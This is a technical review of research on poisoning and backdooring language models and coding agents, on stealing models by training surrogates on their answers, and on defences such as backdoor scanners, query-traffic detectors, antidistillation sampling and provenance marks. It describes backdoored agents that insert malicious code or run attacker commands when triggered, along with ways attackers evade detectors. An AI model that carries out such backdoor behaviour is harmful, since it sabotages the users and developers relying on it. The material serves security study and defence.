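An attacker who wants a model to repeat a falsehood to everyone doesn't need a trigger. My Privacy Blog's *Three clues your LLM may be poisoned* describes a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a medical model's training tokens with misinformation. By the blog's account, the model then produced 7–11% more harmful medical advice. The blog doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

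Zhang and co-workers used the same poison rate in their gibberish attack, but they measured what a model did after a trigger, while the medical study measured how much harmful advice a model gave. The damage in the medical study was more modest, but it could affect patients even without a trigger.

The rule that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents may not apply to attacks like this one. Clean data contains nothing about a rare trigger, but it contains a lot of text about common diseases and vaccines, and most of that text contradicts the poison. The share of false text on a given subject therefore probably matters more than the number of false documents. If so, an obscure treatment would be an easier target than a well-known one. Souly and colleagues tested only attacks that used triggers, so their experiments can't show whether this is true.

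### Poisoned fine-tuning data and tampered checkpoints

A few dozen examples can be a noticeable share of a fine-tuning dataset. Wan and co-workers showed in 2023 that about 100 poisoned examples, spread over several tasks, could make a model fail whenever an input contained the name "Joe Biden".

A dialect can also serve as a trigger. Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights on public instruction data mixed with prompts in African American Vernacular English and toxic, stereotyped replies. When 1% of the data was poisoned, or about 40 of 4,000 examples, the smaller model's replies to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its replies to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little. The effect was stronger in the larger model. A filter that looks for strange strings would not catch such prompts, and speakers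 of the dialect would set off the backdoor by writing as they normally do.

Poisoning is more dangerous in coding agents because they can run programs. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report by Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead such agents to run an attacker's code.

Someone who tampers with a checkpoint may not need training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes planting a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons (the units of the network). The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026).

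Retraining a model isn't much of an obstacle for an attacker either. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher at the security company AISLE, working alone, made several backdoored coding models. Training each one took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor. When asked to change the code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models inserted malicious code every time. The trigger was the project itself, so an attacker could target a project without contacting its developers.

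These attacks take much less effort than poisoning pretraining data. But their success rates are weak evidence of how well web poisoning works, because the attacker can keep adjusting the model until the backdoor works.

### Filtering the text

Souly et al. and Hu et al. inserted the poison directly into the training data, so neither experiment tested whether a filter would remove it. Other researchers have studied how outsiders can get text into web datasets. A filter could probably catch documents with several hundred random tokens easily, since their perplexity is far higher than that of normal text. But a strict filter would also discard some ordinary web text, because much of it is odd too.

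Hu and colleagues' declarations are harder to detect because they read like normal technical documents and contain no imitation chats. When the company path is the trigger, they also contain no rare string. Bouaziz and co-workers went further and taught models a response to a secret prompt that never appeared in the training data.

The share of poisoned documents a filter must catch depends on how many an attacker can plant. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would have to catch nearly all of them because so few are needed. By Souly and colleagues' figures, though, removing 150 of 250 documents would defeat the gibberish attack, because the remaining 100 would be too few. But an attacker who plants 2,500 will still get about 250 past a filter that catches 90%.

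### Training on clean data

Later training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly. In one test, the decline was roughly logarithmic, which means that the success rate falls about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Removing the backdoor completely this way could therefore take a very long time.

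How fast a backdoor weakened during clean training also depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training data, even among backdoors that had worked almost perfectly at the start. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a short run of clean training does not reliably predict how much of a backdoor will remain after a long one.

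Preference training can work much faster, as Sanderson and colleagues found, but only when it discourages the hidden behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose training data to oppose it. Targeted latent adversarial training tries to address this problem by disturbing the model's internal signals during training and teaching it to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

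### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

A backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), so a defender rarely has the examples of the trigger that Kaneko's theorem requires. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, tries to extract them from the model.

The scanner relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise training data. It lets the suspect model generate text freely, since the model may reproduce some of the poisoned examples, and looks for strings that recur. It then tests these strings as possible triggers. According to The Hacker News (2026), two of the signs of a real trigger are that the model's attention concentrates on it in isolation from the rest of the prompt and that the model's output becomes far less random.

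The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and it doesn't retrain the model. In a test on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. It offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows how the approach can fail. The backdoor in this test responded to prompts that expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, so there was no fixed string to memorise. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about a Harry Potter book that wouldn't have triggered it. The paper's own method ranked this question second, between two texts made up of meaningless numbers.

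Other researchers look for backdoors in a model's internal signals while it processes a prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger made the model switch from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal signals into simpler features, and found features that distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But these features didn't necessarily control the response, and the researchers had to suppress other features to stop the model from switching languages.

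*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes linear probes, simple classifiers that use a backdoored model's internal signals to predict when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, the probes scored a prompt that set off the backdoor higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. This worked even when the probe's training examples contained nothing about the trigger. The result may not hold for other kinds of model, or for a backdoor trained to evade the probe.

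Backdoors edited directly into a model's weights may be easier to find than those learned from poisoned data. Microsoft reports that advanced AI agents can detect the unusual changes that Lazarus makes to a checkpoint. Poisoned training data leaves no isolated edits, because the model learns the backdoor along with everything else.

Hu and colleagues recommend a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. Whatever the trigger, their agent has to issue a command to do any damage. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, check each command before it runs and ask a person to approve risky ones. This works well against backdoors that download and run a program, because those commands are easy to recognise. It helps less against a coding agent that adds a subtle flaw to the software it writes, because its commands may all look normal.

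## Experiments on copying a model through its answers

Training a surrogate is easier than recovering weights, because the surrogate only has to learn to give similar answers. Someone who wanted a cheap copy of a hosted tax assistant could proceed in four steps:

1. Choose queries. The attacker collects real questions, for example from a tax forum, or has a program generate them from templates.
2. Collect answers. The attacker sends each question to the victim's API and saves the reply.
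3. Train the surrogate. The attacker usually downloads an open model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the victim's replies, token by token.
4. Measure the result. The attacker tests the surrogate on questions that weren't in the training data.

Experiments differ mainly in how they choose queries and train the surrogate, but the hardest part is measuring what the surrogate learned from the victim. An open model may already answer tax questions well, for example, so a good score after training doesn't show that it learned this from the victim. Researchers have to compare that score with the model's score before training, which several of the experiments below don't report.

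### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate can be more accurate than its victim and still be a poor copy. Suppose the victim answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets only questions 9 and 10 wrong. Surrogate A gets only question 1 wrong. Its accuracy is 90%, compared with the victim's 80%, but the two agree on only seven questions. Surrogate B gets questions 1, 9 and 10 wrong, so its accuracy is only 70%, but it agrees with the victim on nine questions.

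A company that wants to sell a competing service would prefer A, while someone looking for inputs that fool the victim model would prefer B, because B makes the same mistakes as the victim model.

### From digit classifiers to chatbots

Papernot and co-workers wanted this kind of fidelity in 2017. They sent 6,400 queries to a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, trained a substitute on the returned labels, and then altered images until the substitute misread them. MetaMind's classifier also misread 84% of the altered images. *Knockoff Nets* (2019) showed that the queries don't have to resemble the victim's training data. Orekondy and co-workers queried image classifiers with unrelated photographs and made a reasonable copy of a commercial image analysis service for about $30.

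An attacker can copy some text models using queries that make no sense. In 2020, Krishna and co-workers copied services built on BERT, an early Google language model. On a reading comprehension test, the victim scored 90.6 out of 100. A surrogate trained on the victim's answers to random strings of words scored 79.1. Another, trained on its answers to nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages, scored 86.1.

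Later experiments copied chatbots. Jiang (2026) notes in *DistillGuard* that Stanford's Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples generated by GPT-3.5, and that Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality after training on 70,000 shared conversations. In 2023, Gudibande and co-workers examined such claims by training open models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' replies to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. However, training on answers to a broad range of prompts lowered the largest model's score on a test of factual questions from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The model had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. Training instead on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test raised the score to 27%.

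### What reasoning traces changed

Reasoning models write out their working at length, in a reasoning trace, before they answer. A surrogate trained on these traces can learn to imitate the method as well as the result. DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, shows its traces, but the APIs for GPT, Claude and Gemini models return only summaries.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether showing only summaries of a model's reasoning protects it from being copied. The attacker takes a weak open reasoning model, summarises its visible traces and trains a helper model to turn the summaries back into traces. The attacker then uses the helper to expand the victim's summaries into traces and trains the surrogate, the attacker's copy of the victim, on them. These traces may differ from the victim's real reasoning, but they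 only have to be useful for training.

The table shows results for 10,000 queries to R1, the victim model. MATH500 contains competition mathematics, and JEEBench contains harder problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Qwen, with 7 billion weights, and Llama, with 8 billion, are open models.

| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
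| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 17.2% |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% | 45.8% | 18.2% |
| Answers and reconstructed traces | 71.8% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 24.2% |
| Answers and real traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Training on answers alone made Qwen worse, so hiding the reasoning traces did stop the most obvious attack. On JEEBench, reconstructed traces gave Qwen about half the improvement that real ones did. But even the real traces closed only about a quarter of the gap between Qwen and R1, which scores 87.1%. Coding skills transferred less well. Llama's score on a programming test fell from 13.1% to 9.8% after training on R1's real traces.

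Zhang and colleagues also attacked GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model, with 10,000 queries that cost $173. With a helper trained on R1's traces, Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench. It got the same score when trained directly on R1's traces, so the queries to GPT-5.4 mini added nothing on this test. They added about four points on MATH500. A weak helper is more realistic when the victim is far ahead of any open model. With a weak helper, Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench, 3.3 points more than before any training.

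All these scores come from surrogates that have just finished imitating the victim. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that a capable attacker would then train the surrogate further with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's correct attempts, so the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Imitation helps because it lets the surrogate solve some of those problems occasionally, say once in 100 attempts. This would barely change the surrogate's score on an ordinary test, but reinforcement learning can then teach it to solve those problems reliably.

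Javaheri and colleagues used an untrained helper model to expand the summaries. With an open victim model, a surrogate with 3 billion weights did worse when trained on the expanded summaries than on full traces, but reinforcement learning almost eliminated the gap. Expanded summaries and full traces also led to similar final results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose full traces the researchers had obtained through a separate attack. The experiments covered only mathematics and small surrogates. If the result holds more widely, tests that stop after imitation training underestimate what an attacker can get from summaries.

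Attackers have less to work with when an API hides even the summaries of a model's reasoning. Without summaries, Zhang and colleagues' attack on R1 with a weak helper raised Qwen's JEEBench score to 29.7%, barely above its starting point. *RECAST* (2026) also reconstructs reasoning from final answers alone, and describes the result as a proxy whose faithfulness needs checking.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

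Most studies of extraction use their own models, queries and tests, so their results are hard to compare. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, published a common benchmark in October. The victim was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and every surrogate started as the assistant version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each attack could send 1,000 queries. Four of the attacks took their queries from a shared pool, which was 80% real users' requests to chatbots and 20% questions from public datasets. Model Leeching put queries from this pool into templates. QEDKS started from three questions and generated the other 997, 498 from templates and 499 as follow-ups to the victim's answers.

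Accuracy in the table is the average over six tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. Fidelity measures how close the surrogate's replies are in meaning to the victim's, with unrelated texts scoring about 0 and identical ones 1. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in a reply that repeat earlier ones.

| Attack | How the surrogate learns | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
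| SeqKD | Imitates the victim's answers | 61.1% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| SODA | Starts from SeqKD's surrogate and learns to prefer the victim's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Model Leeching | Imitates only the extracted answer, without the surrounding text | 61.1% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | Imitates answers to generated questions | 59.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | Compares its own attempts with the victim's answers | 57.4% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
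| GAD | Trains against a second model that tells its answers from the victim's | 55.8% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Plain imitation did as well as any more elaborate method. In the Model Leeching experiment, the surrogate matched the best accuracy but had the lowest fidelity, which shows that high accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. GAD's surrogate had the highest arithmetic score, 86.1%, but it scored only 35.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and repeated itself heavily.

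The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate experiment with the same two models, SeqKD scored 58.3% after training on 1,000 unprotected answers, nearly three points lower than in the table. When Liu and colleagues switched to Qwen models to test defences, QEDKS scored 63.3% and SeqKD scored 57.6%. But QEDKS trained for twice as many passes and at ten times the learning rate, so its generated questions may not be the reason it scored higher.

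### How much the surrogates learned

Liu and colleagues report neither the victim's accuracy nor the surrogate's accuracy before training, so their table can't show how much ability the attacks transferred. An average of 61.1% could be a gain, a loss or no change.

Bick, Katsch and colleagues (2025), in *Llamba*, happened to test the same 8-billion-weight model on four of the six tasks.

| Task | Before copying (Bick and colleagues) | After SeqKD | Range over the six attacks |
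|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 55.1% | 51.9% | 48.4–56.0% |
| HellaSwag, completing descriptions | 79.3% | 72.2% | 66.4–72.2% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 68.0% | 58.6% | 35.1–63.4% |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 73.9% | 67.3% | 61.0–68.3% |

The model scored lower on almost every test after copying, but this may not mean that copying made it worse. Teams often word and format test questions differently, which can shift scores by several points.

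The benchmark's own results with smaller query budgets are a better guide. SeqKD adjusts the weights once for every 32 answers, so 100 queries produce only three or four small adjustments. At that point the surrogate was almost unchanged, and it scored 60.7%. After 1,000 queries it scored 61.1%. Most likely, copying hardly changed its accuracy, and most of the difference from Bick and colleagues' figures comes from how the two teams ran the tests.

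Fidelity was already 0.343 after 100 queries, so the resemblance to the victim was probably there from the start too. Meta had trained both models and had already trained the smaller one as an assistant, so there was little style left for the attacks to transfer. Sending 1,000 mostly ordinary requests is also a poor way to transfer knowledge.

More queries didn't help much either. Each cell gives accuracy, then fidelity.

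| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SeqKD | 60.7%, 0.343 | 61.1%, 0.337 | 60.5%, 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9%, 0.344 | 61.1%, 0.338 | 61.4%, 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7%, 0.337 | 61.1%, 0.073 | 56.3%, −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9%, 0.350 | 59.1%, 0.349 | 57.7%, 0.350 |

At 10,000 queries, the SeqKD and SODA surrogates had also become very repetitive, with repetition scores above 0.4. In Zhang and colleagues' attack on GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, Qwen's MATH500 score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 queries, which was below the 71.2% it had scored before training, to 80.8% with 15,000. Their queries were all reasoning problems, each with a reconstructed trace. The type of query and the amount of reasoning the attacker recovers seem to matter more than the number of queries.

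### Detecting extraction from the queries

A provider can try to stop an attack before it has answered enough questions. Single queries rarely give an attacker away, so Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare whole windows of traffic with the provider's normal traffic. A small language model represents the meaning of each query as a list of numbers. The detector then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, MMD, between the two sets of queries:

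MMD² = S(normal, normal) + S(incoming, incoming) − 2 × S(normal, incoming)

where S is the average similarity between pairs of queries. If the incoming queries resemble normal ones, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If they are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, the result is 0.4. To set the alarm threshold, the provider compares sets of normal queries with one another and takes the value that 95% of the results stay below. It doesn't need any examples of attacks.

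Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector in June on 14 pairings of attack queries and normal traffic, in windows of 1,500 queries. The table shows the share of windows that set off an alarm, with the false alarm rate in the first column of figures. PRADA and SEAT are older detectors, which the researchers adapted to text.

| Detector | No attack queries | 5% | 10% | 25% | All attack queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
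| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The same three detectors had much less encouraging results in the October benchmark. Liu and colleagues divided each attack's 1,000 queries into batches of 50. MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 batches from QEDKS, but none of the detectors flagged more than one of SeqKD's 20 batches, and MMD flagged none. The benchmark used only four batches of normal queries, so the false alarm rates are rough. PRADA raised a false alarm on one of the four.

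MMD's failure on SeqKD is more likely due to the queries themselves than to the smaller batches. SeqKD's queries came mostly from real chatbot users, while the attackers in the June tests used generated medical questions, templated reading comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. In those tests, MMD detected nearly all windows made up entirely of attack queries, even when the windows contained only 100 queries. MMD measures how unusual the queries are, not what the customer plans to do with the answers, so larger windows won't help if the queries are ordinary.

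Detection can also come too late, since an attacker with a budget of 1,000 queries will finish before a window of 1,500 is full. Shorter windows allow earlier detection but miss diluted attacks. In a test on five of the pairings, when 10% of the queries in each window were attack queries, MMD caught 93.6% of 1,500-query windows and 4.8% of 100-query windows.

Attackers can also adapt by choosing queries closer to normal traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong tested this with an attack on a film review classifier. In the more successful version, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the surrogate's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. At shares of 10% or more, the detector still flagged every window.

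Corrupting the detector's record of normal traffic does more damage. When attack queries made up 1% of this record, detection at a 5% share dropped from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of the record, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of normal windows. An attacker might corrupt the record by starting slowly, so that early queries pass as normal and are added to it.

### Altering the answers

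Anti-distillation defences alter the victim's answers to make them less useful for training another model. Liu and colleagues tested three of these defences, using a Qwen model with 72 billion weights as the victim and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, not trained as an assistant, as the surrogate. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy after 1,000 queries.

| Attack | Unaltered answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
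|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Only one combination, ADS against QEDKS, lowered the surrogate's score by more than about a point, and two raised it slightly. The differences are small and come from single runs, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning can undo the harm a defence does to a surrogate, even when that harm is clear at first. Javaheri and colleagues used the method behind antidistillation sampling (ADS) at strengths that lowered the victim's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The surrogates did worse immediately after imitation, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, which left the victim of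 little use to its users or to anyone copying it.

Jiang tested simpler measures in nine settings, using 10,000 queries, a 14-billion-weight Qwen victim and the 7-billion-weight Qwen assistant from Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The table shows the strongest setting of each measure. The last column, calculated from Jiang's figures, gives the victim's own score with the defence in place, which is the performance ordinary customers would get.

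| Defence | Surrogate, mathematics | Surrogate, programming | Victim, mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| Replacing 30% of answers with wrong ones | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Cutting answers off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Removing the working | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Jiang concludes that most such defences barely hinder copying, but this study doesn't report the surrogate's score before training either. Zhang and colleagues measured 71.2% for the same model on the same 500 mathematics problems, higher than the 67.8% it scored in Jiang's study after training on undefended answers. Even allowing for differences in how the two teams ran the test, there may have been no gain in mathematics for the defences to prevent.

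Removing the working looks like the exception, though the victim's score of 12.6% is suspiciously low. Deleting the steps from a finished solution shouldn't change whether the final answer is right, so the filter must have removed many of the final answers or left them in a form that the scoring didn't recognise. The surrogate may have done badly because it trained on damaged answers rather than because it never saw the reasoning.

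### Proving that a model is a copy

A provider that can't prevent copying may still be able to detect it by putting provenance marks in its answers. The marks should pass into a surrogate trained on those answers, but in Liu and colleagues' tests they often didn't. The detector for ADFP, one of three kinds of mark, scored the SeqKD and SODA surrogates zero whether or not the answers had carried the mark. The GINSEW scores were tiny in every case, and the highest score for a surrogate trained on marked answers was lower than that of a SODA surrogate trained on unmarked ones.

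The third method, Radioactivity, reports a p-value, the probability of seeing such a strong signal by chance in a model that never trained on marked answers. For SeqKD it was 0.32 with the mark and 0.36 without, so neither result is evidence of training on marked answers. For QEDKS it was about 0.00000003 in both cases, so a provider relying on it would have been nearly certain when wrongly accusing the builder of the unmarked surrogate.

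Attackers can also rewrite the answers before training to remove any mark. Liu and colleagues tried a paraphrasing model and translation into French and back. ADFP and GINSEW hadn't left a clear signal in the SeqKD surrogate, so there was nothing to remove. Both kinds of rewriting weakened Radioactivity's already faint signal, but they also reduced fidelity. Across the three marks, it fell from 0.33–0.38 to 0.14–0.17 with paraphrasing and to below 0.09 with translation, which also lowered accuracy to about 50%.

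Lineage tests check whether one model was copied from another without relying on a watermark. DuFFin gives the victim and a suspect model the same multiple-choice questions and counts how often they choose the same option. It assumes that a copy will agree with the victim more often than an unrelated model will. The three surrogates agreed with the victim on 25%, 25% and 47% of 508 questions, while four models that were not copies agreed on 28% to 71%. A randomly chosen surrogate scored higher than a randomly chosen non-copy only 17% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

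The comparison was somewhat unfair to DuFFin because three of the four non-copies were also Qwen models, and the 71% came from a smaller model in the victim's family. But Mistral, the only model from another company, still agreed with the victim on 36% of the questions, more than two of the three surrogates did.

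## Experiments in which poisoning and theft are combined

An outsider can poison training data so that the finished model reveals other people's records. A provider can also use poisoning to hinder someone who tries to copy its model by training a surrogate on the model's answers, because the provider controls those answers.

### Poisoning that makes a model leak

Membership inference works best on outliers, such as mislabelled photographs, because a model rarely predicts their labels correctly unless it has trained on them. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can turn an ordinary record into an outlier.

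An attacker who wants to know whether a record is in the training data gains nothing by adding correctly labelled copies of it, because the model would then be confident about the record whether or not the original was there. The added copies must instead make the model's prediction depend on the original. This is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the k most similar training images. Suppose k is 5 and the record is a photograph of a ship. The attacker adds four copies, two labelled "ship" and two labelled "truck", and a slightly altered fifth copy labelled "truck", then queries the model once with the photograph. If the original is in the data, the five identical images are the nearest neighbours and the model predicts "ship" by three votes to two. If it isn't, the altered copy is the fifth neighbour and the model predicts "truck"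 by three votes to two.

Neural networks are less predictable, so for these the attacker adds several copies of the target with the same wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues picked 250 CIFAR-10 photographs at random, added up to 16 mislabelled copies of each, and trained 128 networks, each on the poison and a random half of the original images. They tried to work out from a network's confidence which of the 250 it had trained on. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, without poison they identified 7% of the photographs a network had trained on, and with eight mislabelled copies of each they identified 59%. Among the 5% of photographs that had been hardest to identify, four copies raised the share identified from 0.1% to 43%.

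One photograph of a ship shows why this works. Without poison, networks trained on the photograph gave the correct label at least 99.99% confidence, and networks not trained on it gave at least 99.98%. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, confidence fell to 0.4–28.5% in the first group and 0–2.4% in the second. The poison lowered every network's confidence in the correct label, but training on the original photograph partly offset the drop.

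Tramèr and colleagues also hid six-digit numbers in about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained small language models on it. The attacker added 64 copies of the passage that preceded a number, each followed by zeros, so that the models learned to predict zeros there and the real number stood out. An attacker who could also choose the preceding passage found half of the numbers within 230 guesses, compared with 9,018 without poisoning. Choosing the text that precedes someone else's secret is difficult, though it may be possible to send the victim a message and wait for a reply. When the attacker couldn't choose the passage, poisoning reduced the number of guesses needed by a factor of only about 3.5.

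The attackers did not try to hide the poison, so a developer who removes duplicates might well find eight identical images or 64 copies of a passage. The attacker also has to know some of the private data already. For images, this means the photograph or one very like it, and for text, at least about eight tokens that come before the secret. The 64 insertions made up 0.3% of a small dataset, and the experiment can't show how many insertions would be needed in a web-sized dataset.

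Tramèr and colleagues say that differentially private training would prevent the attack because it limits the influence of every record, including outliers. They tested a less demanding measure that caps the loss on each example. A moderate cap made poisoning much less useful against a chosen record. The cap had no effect when two parties pooled their data and one of them mislabelled its entire half to expose the other's records.

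### Tampered models that leak a customer's data

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed that an attacker who supplies a pretrained model can tamper with its weights and later reconstruct individual examples from a customer's fine-tuning data.

Such reconstruction is possible because training leaves a trace of each example in the weights. If a unit calculates w·x + b, one training step on an input x adds c·x to w and c to b, for some number c, so dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x. Normally many examples change the same weights, and their traces add up and become hard to separate, but an attacker who sets the weights before training can prepare units that respond to very few inputs.

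The most direct way to read these traces requires the fine-tuned weights, which a customer may never publish. In a different paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) attacked the fine-tuned model using only queries. Their tampering made membership inference considerably more successful on language models and on CLIP, a model that links images with text. The survey *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) describes PreCurious, which prepares a model to memorise private data quickly but finish learning slowly, so that the customer trains it for longer and it memorises more.

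Differential privacy is a less reliable defence here. Developers often accept a loose privacy guarantee because known attacks achieve much less than the guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr found that attacks on their tampered models came close to the theoretical limit, so a loose guarantee offers little protection if the model comes from an untrusted source. The attack fails if the customer gets an unaltered checkpoint from a trusted developer.

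Leaked information about training data can also help an attacker copy a model. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, *A study on learning-based model extraction attacks and defense methods*, Xiao found that model extraction and membership inference can strengthen each other when an attacker alternates between them.

### Answers that spoil a surrogate

A provider can poison a thief's training data by altering the confidence scores it returns, which most customers ignore. Suppose an image classifier gives a picture a 60% chance of being a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a ship. The provider could return 50%, 5% and 45% instead. A customer who only wants the most likely label still gets "cat", but a surrogate model trained on the altered scores learns a false resemblance between cats and ships.

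In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020) chose false probabilities that would push each of the surrogate's training steps as far as possible from the right direction. This multiplied the surrogate's error rate by up to 85, with little effect on honest customers. A thief can respond by discarding the probabilities and training on the top label alone, which *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) tested against this defence. The provider then has to return wrong labels, which harms honest customers too. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) tested two defences that changed only a small fraction of predictions, and in most cases the surrogate's performance fell by no more than 1%.

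A language model's text is what customers pay for as well as what thieves train on, so altering it risks harming both. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, express the provider's trade-off as two conditions:

A(surrogate trained on original answers) − A(surrogate trained on altered answers) > δ

A(victim's original answers) − A(victim's altered answers) ≤ ε

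where A is accuracy. The provider wants a large δ, the harm to the surrogate, and a small ε, the harm to customers. Accuracy doesn't capture all of that harm, since an answer can be correct while its explanation is unreadable.

Antidistillation sampling (ADS), which Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changes how the victim chooses each token. The provider doesn't know what model the thief will train, so it uses a small proxy model in its place. It also makes a damaged copy of the proxy by moving the weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a task such as mathematics. If the damaged copy finds a token more likely than the proxy does, training on that token will tend to damage a surrogate too. For each possible next token x, the provider calculates

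Δ(x) = [log p_damaged(x) − log p_proxy(x)]/s

where s sets the size of the damage, and samples from

new probability of x ∝ p_victim(x) · e^(λΔ(x))

where λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the victim would choose between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, their Δ values are −1 and 1, and λ is 0.5. The new probabilities are 36% and 64%, so the victim now usually picks the token that teaches the surrogate worse.

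In one of Savani and colleagues' tests, the victim still answered 70% of questions correctly, but training on its answers made the surrogate worse. When they instead made the victim's choice of tokens more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20% before the surrogate was harmed as much.

*DOGe* (2025) retrains the victim's final layer to keep its answers correct while making its token probabilities as different as possible from those of several proxy models. The provider can't adjust the strength of this defence without retraining, and Ma and colleagues observe that both DOGe and ADS can produce unnatural text. In their own method, a second language model rewrites the victim's reasoning so that it remains correct and coherent but is less useful for training. This reduced surrogates' accuracy by up to 61.3% without making the victim less accurate, and stronger surrogates lost more accuracy.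 In Liu and colleagues' later benchmark, however, rewriting the reasoning barely affected the surrogates.

A thief may also try to clean the answers before training on them. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style of the reasoning, and the text still damaged the surrogate after a paraphrasing model had reworded it.

### Thieves who choose what to learn from

Researchers first tested most of these defences against a thief who gives every answer equal weight in training. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) studied a thief who gives more weight to useful answers. This thief needs a set of problems with known solutions. For each answer, the thief calculates a value v, which is high if training on the answer would reduce the surrogate's error on those problems. The thief then weights the answer in proportion to e^(ηv), so a higher η makes the thief more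 selective. The answers with low values were mostly repetitive or uninformative, including one that began sensibly and then kept repeating the word "raiding".

The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, for a victim with 7 billion weights and a surrogate with 3 billion. Product of experts, Allouah and colleagues' own defence, combines the victim's token probabilities with those of a weaker proxy. This suppresses tokens to which only the victim assigns a high probability.

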